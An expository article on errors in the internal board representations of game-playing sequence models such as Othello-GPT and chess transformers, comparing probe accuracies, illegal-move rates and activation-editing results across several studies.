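# Errors in the internal board states of game-playing sequence models

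## Board games, sequence models and two kinds of error

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text. Researchers have also trained small sequence models on only the lists of moves from board games, then searched the networks for internal representations of the board. Games suit this work because their rules are short and exact, so a simple program can compute from any list of moves what stands on each square and which moves are legal. Researchers can then check the network against the program's answer.

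*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known example, Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the game Othello. It nearly always predicts legal moves, and Li and colleagues could read the state of the board from its internal activations. Sometimes the board they read out was wrong, and sometimes the predicted move was illegal. Chess models make both kinds of error too. Researchers disagree about whether the errors reveal a faulty internal board, no internal board, or a good model of something other than the rules.

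### Othello and chess as lists of moves

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sort the conditions for a legal move into three rules:

- The player must place the disc on an empty square.
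- The disc must flank at least one opposing disc. That is, an unbroken line of opposing discs (along a row, a column or a diagonal) must lie between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. Every disc caught in this way then flips to the player's colour.
- It must be the player's turn. Turns alternate, except that a player who has no flanking move must pass.

The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

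A list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of each disc. Suppose Black's first two discs are on D4 and E5, and White's are on D5 and E4. Black opens on C5, so the white disc on D5 now lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. White answers on C6, which puts D5 on a diagonal between C6 and E4, and the disc turns white again. The disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but the move list is "C5, C6" and doesn't include D5.

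The list of moves and the rules together determine exactly one board after each move. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) expresses this formally by treating the board as a function of the moves so far. But anyone who has only the list must work out the board by replaying the game or doing an equivalent calculation. They must also work out whose turn it is, because passes are not marked in the list. When one player passes, the other makes two moves in a row, so counting odd and even moves can give the wrong player. Cao and colleagues therefore replay each game to find the player to move.

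The chess models discussed here receive each move as a start square and an end square. In this notation, which Balogh and Jelasity (2026) use in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, "e2e4" means that the piece on e2 has moved to e4. The notation does not name the piece, so the model must also infer that from the earlier moves. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a chess position is easier to follow from its move history than an Othello position, because chess pieces keep their colour, while an Othello disc placed three moves ago may since have changed colour.

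*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trains networks on the board directly. The networks receive the moves of a chess game and must output the full position after each one, with the correct position as the training target. Othello-GPT had no such target, and it acquired whatever information it holds about the board because that information helped it predict the next move.

### How the network turns moves into predictions

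Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). The network first converts each move in the list into a row of 512 numbers, which eight layers then revise in turn. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier moves, and a further step combines it with what is already there. The numbers at any stage are called the network's activations. After the last layer, the network uses the activations at the latest move to calculate the probability that each of the 60 squares is the next move. Its top prediction is the square with the highest probability.

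Training starts from random settings and adjusts them, game after game, to raise the probability of the move actually played. The input contains no rules or board geometry. Li and colleagues note that it does not even indicate that C4 is next to B4.

### Probes and edits

A probe is a small classifier that reads a feature from a network's activations. To build one for Othello-GPT, researchers run the network on many games, record the activations at a chosen layer, and compute the true board after each move with an ordinary program. They train the probe to predict a square's content from the activations, then test it on held-out games. After "C5, C6", for example, a probe for square D5 should take the 512 activation values and return "white". Probes for all 64 squares together give the decoded board.

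The simplest probe is linear. For each possible content of the square, it has a list of weights w and a constant b. It computes the score w·x + b from the activations x and returns the content with the highest score. Li and colleagues got poor results when they used linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty, and much better results with a small two-layer network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc by whether it belongs to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly. In the example, Black moves next, so the white disc on D5 counts as "yours".

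*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe may be powerful enough to compute the board itself, in which case we learn little about the network from its success. Part of a probe's score may also come from the placement of discs alone, without working out any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports an estimate of how much of the board one can predict this way. The linear probe for black and white did no better than that estimate, but the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" did far better.

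A good probe shows only that the activations carry information about the board, which the network might not use. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, run the remaining layers, and check whether the predicted moves change to match the edited board.

In the position after "C5, C6", Black can legally play C7, D6, E3 or F4. If a researcher edits the activations so that the probe returns black for D5 instead of white, then on the edited board D6 no longer captures anything, while B7 and F3 become legal. If the network uses this board information, it should shift probability from D6 towards B7 and F3.

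Li and colleagues made such edits by adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board. They had to repeat this at each later layer because the following layer partly undid the change. Nanda and colleagues found that a single addition at each layer was enough, using x′ = x + αd, where d is the direction that the probe associates with the desired content and α sets the size of the edit. To score an edit, Li and colleagues took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. Over 1,000 positions from legal play, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edits, against 2.68 without them. The edits worked about as well on boards that no legal game can reach. This is strong evidence that the synthetic version of Othello-GPT uses the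 information, but whether the network therefore represents the board depends on one's theory of representation.

### Synthetic and curated games

Synthetic games consist of randomly chosen legal moves, while curated games are ones that people or engines played to win. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games and another on championship games from two online archives, which together held about 140,000 games. The training sets differed in both size and kind, so a difference between the two versions' errors could come from either. For chess, Balogh and Jelasity varied both. They used synthetic sets of 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games, and curated sets of 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million games by human players on the website Lichess.

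Next-move training favours the move that was played, whatever the reason for it, so its effect depends on the kind of game. In synthetic games every legal move is equally likely, so the best prediction gives all legal moves the same probability and illegal moves none. In curated games a legal blunder may be almost as rare as an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity observe that next-move training on such games gives a model no way to tell the two apart.

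### Wrong boards and illegal moves

These models can make two kinds of error. The decoded board can differ from the true board on one or more squares, or the model's top predicted move can be illegal.

For the second kind of error, researchers usually report the illegal-move rate, which is the share of positions where the model's top prediction is illegal. Cao and colleagues instead add up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The two measures differ because a model can rank a legal move first every time and still leave some probability on illegal ones. Balogh and Jelasity apply a stricter test. They call a model sound if it never predicts an illegal move after any legal sequence that allows a further move. A single counterexample therefore makes a model unsound, even if its illegal-move rate is very low.

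An error in the decoded board does not have to lead to an illegal move. After "C5, C6", the move C7 is legal for Black because C7 is empty, C6 is white and C5 is black. An error at E4 in the decoded board would not change that. Nanda and colleagues found wrong boards alongside legal moves in real runs of the network. Towards the end of a game, there are more positions in which no layer yields a fully correct board, yet the version they studied, trained on synthetic games, hardly ever predicts an illegal move (about one time in ten thousand, by the count of Li and colleagues). Nanda and colleagues suggest that late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal, the network can find legal moves by a simpler method that does not need the whole board.

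A model can also predict an illegal move when its decoded board correctly shows that the move is illegal. Balogh and Jelasity played chess against their models and chose, at each turn, the legal move that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. If the wrong boards were responsible for the illegal moves that the models predicted in reply, those moves should have been legal on the decoded board. In the models trained on the largest sets of games, only 2 to 19 per cent of them were. (The paper's text and table caption give this ratio in opposite ways, but only the caption fits the paper's conclusion.) When the move was illegal on both boards, the decoded board may still have been wrong elsewhere, but that would not explain the move.

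An incorrect square in the decoded board may come from an error in the network's activations or in the probe, the classifier that reads them. The decoded board alone is not enough to tell which.

### Three readings of the errors

Researchers can read these errors in three ways, and each reading leads to different predictions.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates an internal board and then predicts moves from it. Under the misrepresentation reading, the network works this way and makes errors when a square on its internal board is wrong. If this is right, most of its illegal moves should be legal on the decoded board, and an edit that corrects the square should also correct the move.

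On one interpretation, the network has no board model, only many local rules that link patterns in the move list to individual squares and moves, and the probe assembles a board from their results. If so, errors should appear where the rules conflict or where none applies, and the network's predictions for the same position should vary with the moves that led to it.

On the training-games reading, the network accurately models the games in its training data, and legality is only one of the regularities in those games. If so, illegal moves should be rare in positions that resemble the training games and more common in legal positions that such games rarely reach. A model trained on curated games should also give blunders about as little probability as illegal moves.

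## How often the decoded board is wrong and the predicted move illegal

Most of what researchers know about these errors comes from a single network, the synthetic version of Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues made public and later teams have mostly reused. Because the network is the same, differences between their results usually come from the probe, the labels or the test games.

### Illegal moves in Othello

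Li and colleagues tested their network on games it had not seen in training. The version trained on synthetic games predicted an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, and the version trained on championship games did so 5.17 per cent of the time. With random weights, before any training, the network's illegal-move rate was 93.29 per cent.

A network could achieve a low illegal-move rate by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a new network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. Its illegal-move rate was 0.02 per cent, although its training data excluded a quarter of the possible games. They note that other openings can lead to some of the same boards, so the test rules out only memorised move sequences.

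Nanda and colleagues also measured how often the network's top move was illegal after each layer. To do this, they applied the network's final step, which turns activations into move probabilities, to each layer's activations. The top move was illegal in 21.5 per cent of positions after the first layer, 4.9 per cent after the fifth, 0.4 per cent after the seventh and 0.1 per cent after the last. The final figure is ten times the rate that Li and colleagues found for the same network, a gap that Nanda and colleagues do not discuss. Li and colleagues' rate rests on far more data, almost 3.8 million validation games against 1,000 test games.

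A much larger number comes from Cao and colleagues, who report a probability of 7.1 per cent for an illegal move at move 58. They had the network generate 1,000 whole games, drawing each move at random in proportion to the probability that the network gave it and keeping any illegal moves. Let p be the total probability on illegal moves at a position. The caption of their plot presents the 7.1 per cent as the value of p at move 58. According to the formula in their appendix, however, the plotted quantity is

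1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₜ),

which is the chance that at least one illegal move has occurred by move t. Spread over some 56 positions, 7.1 per cent comes to about 0.13 per cent per move. A cumulative chance tends to rise as a game goes on, so the curve does not show that late moves are riskier than early ones.

The network can give illegal moves 0.13 per cent of the probability even though its top prediction is illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Suppose that ten moves are legal and the network gives each of them just under 10 per cent, with 0.13 per cent scattered over the illegal squares. The top prediction is then always legal, but a program that draws moves at random according to these probabilities will pick an illegal one about once in 800 moves. These small chances add up over a long game, and 115 of the 1,000 generated games contained an illegal move. That share is higher than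 7.1 per cent partly because the curve averages only over games that are still legal, which excludes those in which the network has already made an illegal move.

### The decoded board, layer by layer

Li and colleagues report the share of squares that a probe gets wrong when labelling each one black, white or empty. With their nonlinear probe on the synthetic version, the error fell steadily from 11.3 per cent after the first layer to 1.7 per cent after the seventh, then rose to 4.6 per cent after the eighth. On the championship version, the error was lowest after the fourth layer, at 9.4 per cent, and was 12.4 per cent after the eighth.

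These error rates need a baseline, since a probe can score well even on an untrained network. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for about half of all squares. A nonlinear probe on the untrained network was wrong for only about 26 per cent, because even random weights preserve some information about earlier moves. Training the network therefore accounts for the fall from about 26 per cent to 1.7 per cent in one version and 9.4 per cent in the other. Random variation in training the probes does not explain the fall, because the error rates had standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points across 100 runs with different random seeds.

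Linear probes with the same labels did badly at every layer. Their lowest error was 20.4 per cent for the synthetic version and 23.6 per cent for the championship version, compared with at least 26.7 per cent for the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it does so nonlinearly.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues reached a different conclusion by labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. On the synthetic version, their linear probe for black, white and empty was right for 75.0 per cent of squares at best, and a nonlinear probe was right for 98.7 per cent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right for 99.6 per cent.

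Linear probes did poorly at decoding discs as black or white because the network labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player to move, so the label changes with every move. A disc on D5 marked as belonging to that player is black when Black is about to play and white when White is. Over many positions the two meanings cancel out, so no single direction in the activations stands for "black". A linear probe can add up evidence along a direction, but it cannot reverse what that evidence means depending on whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe can, which is why it succeeded with the black and white labels.

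The linear probe for black and white had an error of 25 per cent, only slightly better than the roughly 27 per cent expected from a probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random. After moves 1 to 59, the board holds between 5 and 63 discs, or 34 on average, so such a probe would get about 17 of the 64 squares wrong.

The linear probe for black and white discs gets an average of 16 squares wrong per board. On the same network, a probe that instead labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's gets about a quarter of a square wrong. An error in the decoded board can therefore come from the researcher's choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

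The rise in error after the last layer seems to have much the same cause. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes for "mine" and "yours" on the synthetic version and found accuracies of 99.40, 99.48 and 99.43 per cent after the sixth, seventh and eighth layers. The drop from the seventh layer to the eighth was 0.05 percentage points, compared with almost three for the nonlinear probe for black and white.

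Even the better labels can be wrong, because Nanda and colleagues assign them by odd and even move numbers, which fails after a pass. If the network still tracked the turn correctly, the probe's output would then differ from the labels on every disc. Cao and colleagues, who replay each game, report no higher accuracy than Nanda and colleagues do, so passes probably explain little of the remaining error. The two teams also trained their probes differently, so the comparison is loose.

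Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, changed the form of the probe and kept the labels. An ordinary linear probe has a separate list of 512 weights for each of the 192 pairs of a square and a content, which makes 98,304 weights. Their tensor product probe builds each pair from two parts. It learns a vector r of 52 numbers for each square and a vector f of two numbers for each content. A further set of weights turns the network's activations into a 52 × 2 matrix B. The score for a given content on a given square is then

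score = rᵀBf,

and the probe returns the content with the highest score. It has 56,582 parameters, about 58 per cent as many as the linear probe, and was right for 99 per cent of squares.

To test whether any compression of the linear probe would have done as well, Lee and colleagues shrank it to the same size with a standard method, truncated singular value decomposition. Its accuracy fell to 85 per cent, so the division into squares and contents captures something that general compression misses. For a typical square, roughly 60 per cent of the nearest vectors belong to squares that touch it, so the vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that the network itself stores the board in this form.

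The choice of probe also affects the number of errors. Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe and a tensor product probe on the same activations, taken after the sixth layer. The linear probe was right for 99.37 per cent of squares and the tensor product probe for 99.20 per cent. At least a fifth of the tensor product probe's errors must therefore come from the probe itself, because the linear probe decoded those squares correctly from the same activations. These figures don't show how many of the linear probe's errors a better probe would remove.

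### From single squares to whole boards

An accuracy of 99.6 per cent per square means an average of 64 × 0.004, or about 0.26, wrong squares on a 64-square board. If errors on different squares were independent, about 77 per cent of boards (0.996⁶⁴) would have no errors, and almost one in four would have at least one.

Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe has a much higher error rate on the same network. It gets 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, or about 1.1 per board. If errors were independent, only about a third of boards would be fully correct. For the network trained on championship games, the error rate is 9.4 per cent, or about six squares per board, and under the same assumption about one board in 500 would be fully correct.

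The errors are probably not independent, for two reasons. A single move can flip several discs, so if the network misses one capture, all the discs in that line will be wrong. Errors are also more common at some stages of the game than at others, so they cluster on certain boards. For a given average number of wrong squares, clustering raises the share of boards that are fully correct. If every board with errors had two wrong squares, for example, 87 per cent of boards would be fully correct.

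Every imperfect board has at least one wrong square, so an average of 0.26 wrong squares per board means that at most 26 per cent of boards are imperfect. At least 74 per cent are therefore fully correct by this probe, however the errors are distributed. If errors cluster on the same boards, the share of fully correct boards is higher than 77 per cent, and the imperfect boards have several wrong squares each.

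Even if only 5 per cent of decoded boards contained an error, wrong boards would be 500 times as common as illegal moves from the synthetic version, so most wrong boards must come with a legal top prediction.

### Where in a game the errors fall

The linear probes become less accurate towards the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues give two possible explanations without choosing between them. Late in the game, the network sometimes finds the legal moves by a simpler method before it has finished computing the board. This method may make the full board unnecessary, so the network doesn't fully compute it. Or the network may have learned the method because the full board is hard to compute late in the game.

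Part of the decline may come from the growing number of discs on the board. Empty squares are easy to identify because a square stays empty until someone plays on it and never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty from filled squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy after only the first attention step of the first layer. A disc's colour is harder to read because it depends on every later capture. The board holds 14 discs after move 10 and 54 after move 50, so even if the chance of misreading a disc stayed the same all game, there would be almost four times as many errors per board at move 50. The accuracy curve combines all 64 squares, so it doesn't show how much of the decline comes from this effect and how much from the network tracking each disc less well.

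Li and colleagues grouped squares by how many moves had passed since their contents last changed, and measured the accuracy of nonlinear probes in each group. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had kept their state for some time, and less accurate on squares that had changed very recently or had stayed the same for very long. The researchers interpret the lower accuracy on recently changed squares as uncertainty before the network has updated the board, and that on long-unchanged squares as forgetting.

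The evidence that the network forgets old states is weaker than the evidence that it makes errors on fresh changes. A square can have been unchanged for 40 moves only after move 40, so the oldest states all come from the part of the game in which accuracy falls anyway. Li and colleagues did not separate the effect of a state's age from that of the stage of the game. Errors on fresh changes are harder to explain this way, because fresh changes happen at every stage. Results from Nanda and colleagues give some support for these errors. Their linear probes for the discs flipped by the latest move reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed flips and false alarms, of 97.1 per cent at best. The network therefore holds good information about the newest flips, but the score leaves room for errors.

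### Chess

Before Othello-GPT existed, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues studied the same questions in chess. For *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), they trained transformers on move lists from Millionbase, a database of high-quality games. They tested whether a model tracked the board by giving it only the start square of a move and checking which end square it predicted, which doesn't require the kind of probe described here. If a bishop is on the start square and the model predicts a bishop's move, it has apparently kept track of the piece. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a thesis with a chapter on this work, reports the main result, that with enough training data the models learn to track pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy. This evidence comes from the models' predictions, so it doesn't show how they hold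 the information internally.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of a chess model. The board was easiest to read in the middle to late layers, and the players' skill, which the model can infer from their moves, in the final layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with an estimate of skill.

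Balogh and Jelasity provide the most detailed chess figures. They trained 24 networks of the same design, each with about 86 million parameters, on six sets of games. On 10,000 unseen games per set, between 94.65 and 99.98 per cent of the predicted moves were legal. The rate depended on both the games and the training method. They trained some networks to predict the next move and others to give every legal continuation equal probability, and they combined each method with joint training of a board probe. The lowest rate came from training on 500,000 synthetic games with the equal-probability target and the joint probe, and the highest from training on the Lichess games with the equal-probability target.

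Ordinary next-move training gives the fairest comparison with Othello-GPT. With 500,000 games, the illegal-move rate was almost the same for synthetic games (3.66 per cent) and curated ones (3.60 per cent). With more data, it fell to 0.14 per cent for 10 million synthetic games and 0.15 per cent for 16 million Lichess games.

The synthetic version of Othello-GPT was trained on almost 180 times as many games as the championship version (20 million against about 112,000). Results from the chess networks suggest that this difference could explain much of the gap between the two versions' illegal-move rates, 0.01 per cent for the synthetic version and 5.17 per cent for the championship version. The kind of game may still matter, because each chess network was tested on games like its training games, and attacks with unusual legal moves produce far more errors.

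Balogh and Jelasity trained a linear probe to classify each square as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece, six for each side. After ordinary training on the Lichess games, the probe was right for 96.98 per cent of squares, or wrong for an average of 1.9 squares per board. After training on 500,000 synthetic games, it was right for only 84.16 per cent. They describe their probes as on par with or better than Karvonen's.

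The average over all squares overstates how well the chess probes read pieces. A chessboard never holds more than 32 pieces, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be right on at least half of the squares. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also measured accuracy on only the squares that held a piece or that the probe predicted to hold one. This accuracy was 91.82 per cent for the Lichess network and 60.05 per cent for the network trained on 500,000 synthetic games. Late in the game the probes became worse at reading pieces, but the overall accuracy stayed high because more squares were empty. In Othello the board fills up as the game goes on, so the same weakness does show in the average.

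Two choices by Balogh and Jelasity may have made the model's internal chess boards look less accurate than they are. They decoded the board from the activations after the last layer, although Karvonen found it easier to decode from earlier layers. They also labelled pieces as white or black, which had made linear probes less accurate in Othello. This labelling reduced accuracy much less in chess, perhaps because a chess piece never changes colour.

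Joint training, in which the network learned to output the board along with the next move, removed nearly all of the measured board errors. The probe's accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent or more on the three largest sets of games. But the illegal-move rate also rose slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15 per cent for the synthetic games, from 0.23 to 0.25 per cent for the Stockfish games and from 0.15 to 0.17 per cent for the Lichess games.

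### The measurements compared

The table gives results from the best layer for each Othello probe and from the last layer for the chess probes. The number of wrong squares per board is the error per square multiplied by 64. All the trained networks in the table learned by ordinary next-move prediction. The table omits the 7.1 per cent from Cao and colleagues because that figure describes whole games, while the last column describes single predictions.

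| Network and training games | Source | Probe | Squares wrong | Wrong squares per board | Illegal-move rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, untrained | Li and colleagues | nonlinear, black/white | 25.4% | 16.3 | 93.29% |
| Othello, championship (about 112,000) | Li and colleagues | nonlinear, black/white | 9.4% | 6.0 | 5.17% |
| Othello, synthetic (20 million) | Li and colleagues | nonlinear, black/white | 1.7% | 1.1 | 0.01% |
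| Othello, synthetic (20 million) | Nanda and colleagues | linear, black/white | 25.0% | 16.0 | 0.1% |
| Othello, synthetic (20 million) | Nanda and colleagues | linear, mine/yours | 0.4% | 0.26 | 0.1% |
| Othello, synthetic (20 million) | Cao and colleagues | linear, mine/yours | 0.52% | 0.33 | – |
| Othello, synthetic (20 million) | Lee and colleagues | tensor product, mine/yours | about 1% | about 0.6 | – |
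| Chess, synthetic (500,000) | Balogh and Jelasity | linear, black/white | 15.84% | 10.1 | 3.66% |
| Chess, synthetic (2 million) | Balogh and Jelasity | linear, black/white | 8.22% | 5.3 | 0.86% |
| Chess, synthetic (10 million) | Balogh and Jelasity | linear, black/white | 4.46% | 2.9 | 0.14% |
| Chess, Millionbase (500,000) | Balogh and Jelasity | linear, black/white | 9.86% | 6.3 | 3.60% |
| Chess, Stockfish (8 million) | Balogh and Jelasity | linear, black/white | 3.60% | 2.3 | 0.23% |
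| Chess, Lichess (16 million) | Balogh and Jelasity | linear, black/white | 3.02% | 1.9 | 0.15% |

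## The view that the model represents the board and sometimes misrepresents it

On this view, Othello-GPT's illegal moves are like the mistakes of a blindfold chess player. The player hears the moves, keeps the position in memory, and may try to move a bishop that the opponent captured earlier. The player knows how bishops move but has forgotten that this one was captured.

### The argument from blindfold chess

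This comparison appeared online soon after Li and colleagues released their paper. In January 2023 gjm summarised the results on the discussion forum LessWrong in the post *Large language models learn to represent the world*. A commenter who had trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on chess games replied that a transformer has to rebuild the position from the move list before every prediction, and compared this to "blindfold blitz chess". If the rebuilt position contains an error, the chosen move can be illegal in the real game and still be, in the commenter's words, "a legal move given your reconstruction". A network could therefore have learned the rules perfectly and still make the one illegal prediction in 10,000 that Li and colleagues measured.

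Gwern Branwen, a writer known for his experiments with GPT-2, very probably wrote the reply. It mentions "our chess GPT-2 work", and Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) describes such a project by Branwen and Shawn Presser. The blog also quotes Branwen making much the same argument three years before the reply. He said that a model given only moves must build up the position from scratch every time, and might do much better if it were given the position with each move.

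"Blitz" in this comparison refers to the number of steps available. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can run to 60 moves, so the network can't replay a whole game by updating the board one move per layer, as Nanda and colleagues also note. It has to use a shorter calculation, which may fail in some positions.

In a game against GPT-2, the blogger Scott Alexander moved his queen to e1. GPT-2 later put its own queen on a5, where Alexander's queen could capture it along the diagonal. GPT-2 may have lost track of which piece stood on e1. But a reader of the blog, ggreer, noted that a queen on a5 often gives check to a king on e1, and thought GPT-2 had repeated a familiar pattern. The move was legal, so the game doesn't show which explanation is right.

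The LessWrong reply also cited the errors that Li and colleagues' probes made in decoding the board. This evidence is now weaker, because most of those errors disappeared once Nanda and colleagues labelled discs as "mine" and "yours".

The reply's author also predicted that a network given the full board as input, with nothing to reconstruct, would come much closer to never predicting an illegal move. Toshniwal and colleagues had already found something similar in chess, where adding partial information about the board to the training sequences improved piece tracking. Balogh and Jelasity's joint training taught networks to output an almost perfect board without making them predict fewer illegal moves. That result does not directly test the prediction, because the networks had the board as a training target, not as an input, and still had to reconstruct it.

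### From a wrong square to an illegal move

In one Othello position, it is Black's turn, and three neighbouring squares on a row hold a black disc (C3), a white disc (D3) and no disc (E3). Black can play E3, because the new disc would trap the white disc between itself and the black disc on C3.

Now suppose that Black's previous move was D2, which captured the disc on D3 against a black disc on D4, and that White's reply left D3 black. Playing E3 would no longer capture anything on this row, so the move is illegal unless it captures along another line. If the network's internal board still shows D3 as white after the capture, the network will still predict E3 as a legal move, because it applies the capture rule correctly to an incorrect board.

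The network can also leave out a legal move because it misrepresents the board. If D3 is white but the network represents it as black, the network will leave out E3. This omission doesn't raise the illegal-move rate, because the network's top prediction will normally be another legal move.

Even an error that adds an illegal move will often go unnoticed. Suppose that ten moves are legal and the network's board wrongly makes E3 legal too. A network trained on synthetic games gives about the same probability to every move that is legal on its board, so E3 would be its top move only about one time in eleven. If the network's information about D3 is uncertain, E3 will get less probability than the other ten moves and will almost never be the top move.

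These effects help explain why wrong boards seem to be hundreds of times as common as illegal top predictions, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. Some wrong squares must also have no effect on which moves are legal, and some errors must come from the probe.

### Editing one square by gradient descent

The main evidence that the network uses its board comes from edits. Li and colleagues made theirs in the following steps:

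1. They gave the network a partial game and let it compute the activations up to a chosen layer.
2. They picked one square and a new content for it, for example black instead of white, which gave a changed board B′.
3. They measured the mismatch L between the probe's output and B′, then moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduces it: x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is the size of the step. They repeated this step several times and left the weights of the network and the probe unchanged.
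4. They ran the next layer on the new activations, edited its output in the same way, and continued to the last layer.

The intervention changed only the activations at the latest move, from which the network makes its prediction. It worked best when it started after the fourth layer, which meant editing the output of five layers.

On 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, the average number of errors per position fell from 2.59 to 0.06, slightly below the 0.12 on reachable boards. Errors always come in pairs, because each illegal move among the scored top predictions displaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means at most 60 of the 1,000 reachable positions had any error, and 0.06 means at most 30 of the unreachable ones did.

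The edits that produce unreachable boards matter for the misrepresentation reading because a board with one wrong square is often one that no legal game can produce. If the network could handle only boards like those in its training games, an error that arose without editing might lead to random output. The edits suggest that the network would instead predict moves that fit the wrong board.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find out which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square's content in the activations, one at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the version trained on synthetic games, the squares with a large effect were almost always exactly those that made the move legal. For E3 in the example above, these would be C3, D3 and E3 itself. In the championship version, many other squares mattered. Li and colleagues attribute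 this to strategy, since a strong player's choice depends on much more of the board than legality does.

### Editing by adding a vector

When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the model's internal board with a single addition at each layer, errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 per position, about the same as with the gradient method.

They also tried edits that Li and colleagues had not. They erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. They also edited 1,000 positions from after move 30, where the network often finds the legal moves before it has a fully correct board. Errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network uses the board in late positions too, perhaps to refine moves it found by a simpler method.

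The remaining edit is the closest to the error in the E3 example. Nanda and colleagues randomly picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the probe's direction for "flipped" from the activations. They then compared the predicted moves with those that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The edit worked less well than the others, perhaps because the network also has other evidence of the flip. Still, weakening the information about a capture is often enough to make the network predict moves for a board on which the capture never happened.

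| Edit | Source | Errors per position without the edit | Errors per position with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one disc, reachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip one disc, unreachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip one disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase one disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit one disc after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |
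| Remove the "flipped" signal from one disc | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The score depends only on how the moves are ranked, so it can hide that an edit only partly succeeded. Nanda first reported edits of this kind in March 2023, in the post *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world*. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports that the newly legal moves in those early edits received much less probability than the moves that were already legal.

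### Why later layers undo an edit

Li and colleagues edited the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but when they decoded the board after the sixth, the disc had gone back to its original colour. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the network eventually stopped restoring the original colour.

The network can restore the disc because the edit leaves most of the evidence in place. Li and colleagues changed the activations only at the latest move, so those at earlier moves still contained accurate information about the game, and attention in the next layer brought some of it in again. Nanda and colleagues, who also had to edit several layers, offer two explanations. One is that each layer adds to the activations without erasing what earlier layers wrote, so later layers can still use the old information about the square. The other is that the network repairs itself after damage, as researchers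 have observed in larger language models.

Both explanations suggest that the network refines its estimate of the board from layer to layer, rather than computing the board once and then relying on it. The accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' linear probes, for example, rose from 90.9 per cent after the first layer to 99.6 per cent after the seventh.

On the misrepresentation reading, a random slip in one layer should rarely cause an illegal move, because later layers will tend to correct it. The errors that reach the output are more likely to come from a faulty calculation that affects several layers in the same way, or from a slip too late for another layer to correct. Similarly, a blindfold player who is unsure about a square can go back over the moves, but this won't help if the player misremembers one of them.

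Any network that keeps gathering evidence from the move list would pull an edited square back towards the true board, so the restoration may not be a special mechanism for correcting errors. Such a network would do the same for a square it got wrong by itself, provided the later evidence was right.

### Replacing the whole board

Baldwin, a research fellow at the University of Chicago, trained a new network of the same design on 5 million synthetic games. Its predictions were legal in 99.8 per cent of positions, so it made illegal moves about 20 times as often as Li and colleagues' network. Baldwin found that adding a vector at one layer could be enough to make the predictions match an edited board. In one example, an edit at the fourth layer flipped two discs, and the network stopped giving probability to moves that were illegal on the edited board and spread the probability evenly over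 the legal ones. Baldwin had to tune the size of the edit, and reported examples rather than an average score for single-square edits, which may be why the result differs from those of the earlier teams.

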